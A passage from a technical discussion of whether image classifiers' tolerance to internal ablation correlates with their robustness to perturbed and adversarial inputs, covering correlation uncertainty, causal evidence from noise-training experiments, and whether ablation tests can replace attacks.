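None of the five interventions measured the correlation between withstanding internal damage and withstanding perturbed inputs, and the example shows why a result from one set of networks might not carry over to another. The correlation in the example is perfect within each kind of layer but only 0.36 across all four cases. Real networks differ in margins, redundancy, and how strongly their early layers respond to input changes, so the correlation will depend on which networks the experimenter chooses.

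Differences in clean accuracy alone could also produce a correlation, so the threshold has to account for them. The search effort also has to match.

A correlation measured across only a few networks is also imprecise. If ten networks show a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.9, so the true correlation could be zero. With 50 networks and the same correlation, the interval is about 0.26 to 0.68. Fifty training runs of one design would still provide little evidence about other designs.

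### Does one budget affect the other?

The shaped-noise experiment gives the best evidence of a causal link. The researchers retrained the same layers on the same clean images, changed only the shape of the noise, and more than doubled accuracy on blurred and rotated images. This supports the narrow claim that training a network to tolerate the internal changes caused by a particular input change makes it more robust to that input change. The noise covariance came from altered images, so retraining gave the later layers some indirect information about the damage they would face.

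Little evidence supports the broader claim that making a classifier generally more resistant to internal damage also makes it more robust to perturbed inputs. Equal noise did not protect against blur or rotation. The penalty on sensitive features had a smaller effect than the PGD results suggested, and the results with approximated neurons may be largely due to masking. Leavitt and Morcos showed that changing selectivity changes robustness to altered images, but they did not measure the effect on ablation budgets.

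In the other direction, the digit classifiers of Tsai and colleagues show that improving an input budget can reduce an internal one.

### Can an ablation test replace an attack?

Replacing attacks requires much more than a positive correlation. Suppose the two budgets follow a joint bell-shaped (bivariate normal) distribution across networks, with correlation $r$. If an engineer picks two networks at random, the one with the larger ablation budget also has the larger input budget with probability

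$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

A correlation of 0.5 puts two networks in the right order 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even a correlation of 0.9 gives the wrong order for about one pair in seven. The engineer also can't determine from the order alone how large a change either network can withstand.

None of the work above shows a correlation that strong across a broad range of classifiers. The example also shows a limit of ablation, since two of its networks have identical ablation curves but input budgets that differ by a factor of ten. More silencing orders or more test images would not distinguish them.

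Internal measurements can still make attacks stronger. Suri and Evans trained a network with a penalty on sensitive features. Attacks that used 16 features chosen by their sensitivity found errors in this network that PGD had missed with 100 steps and 20 restarts.
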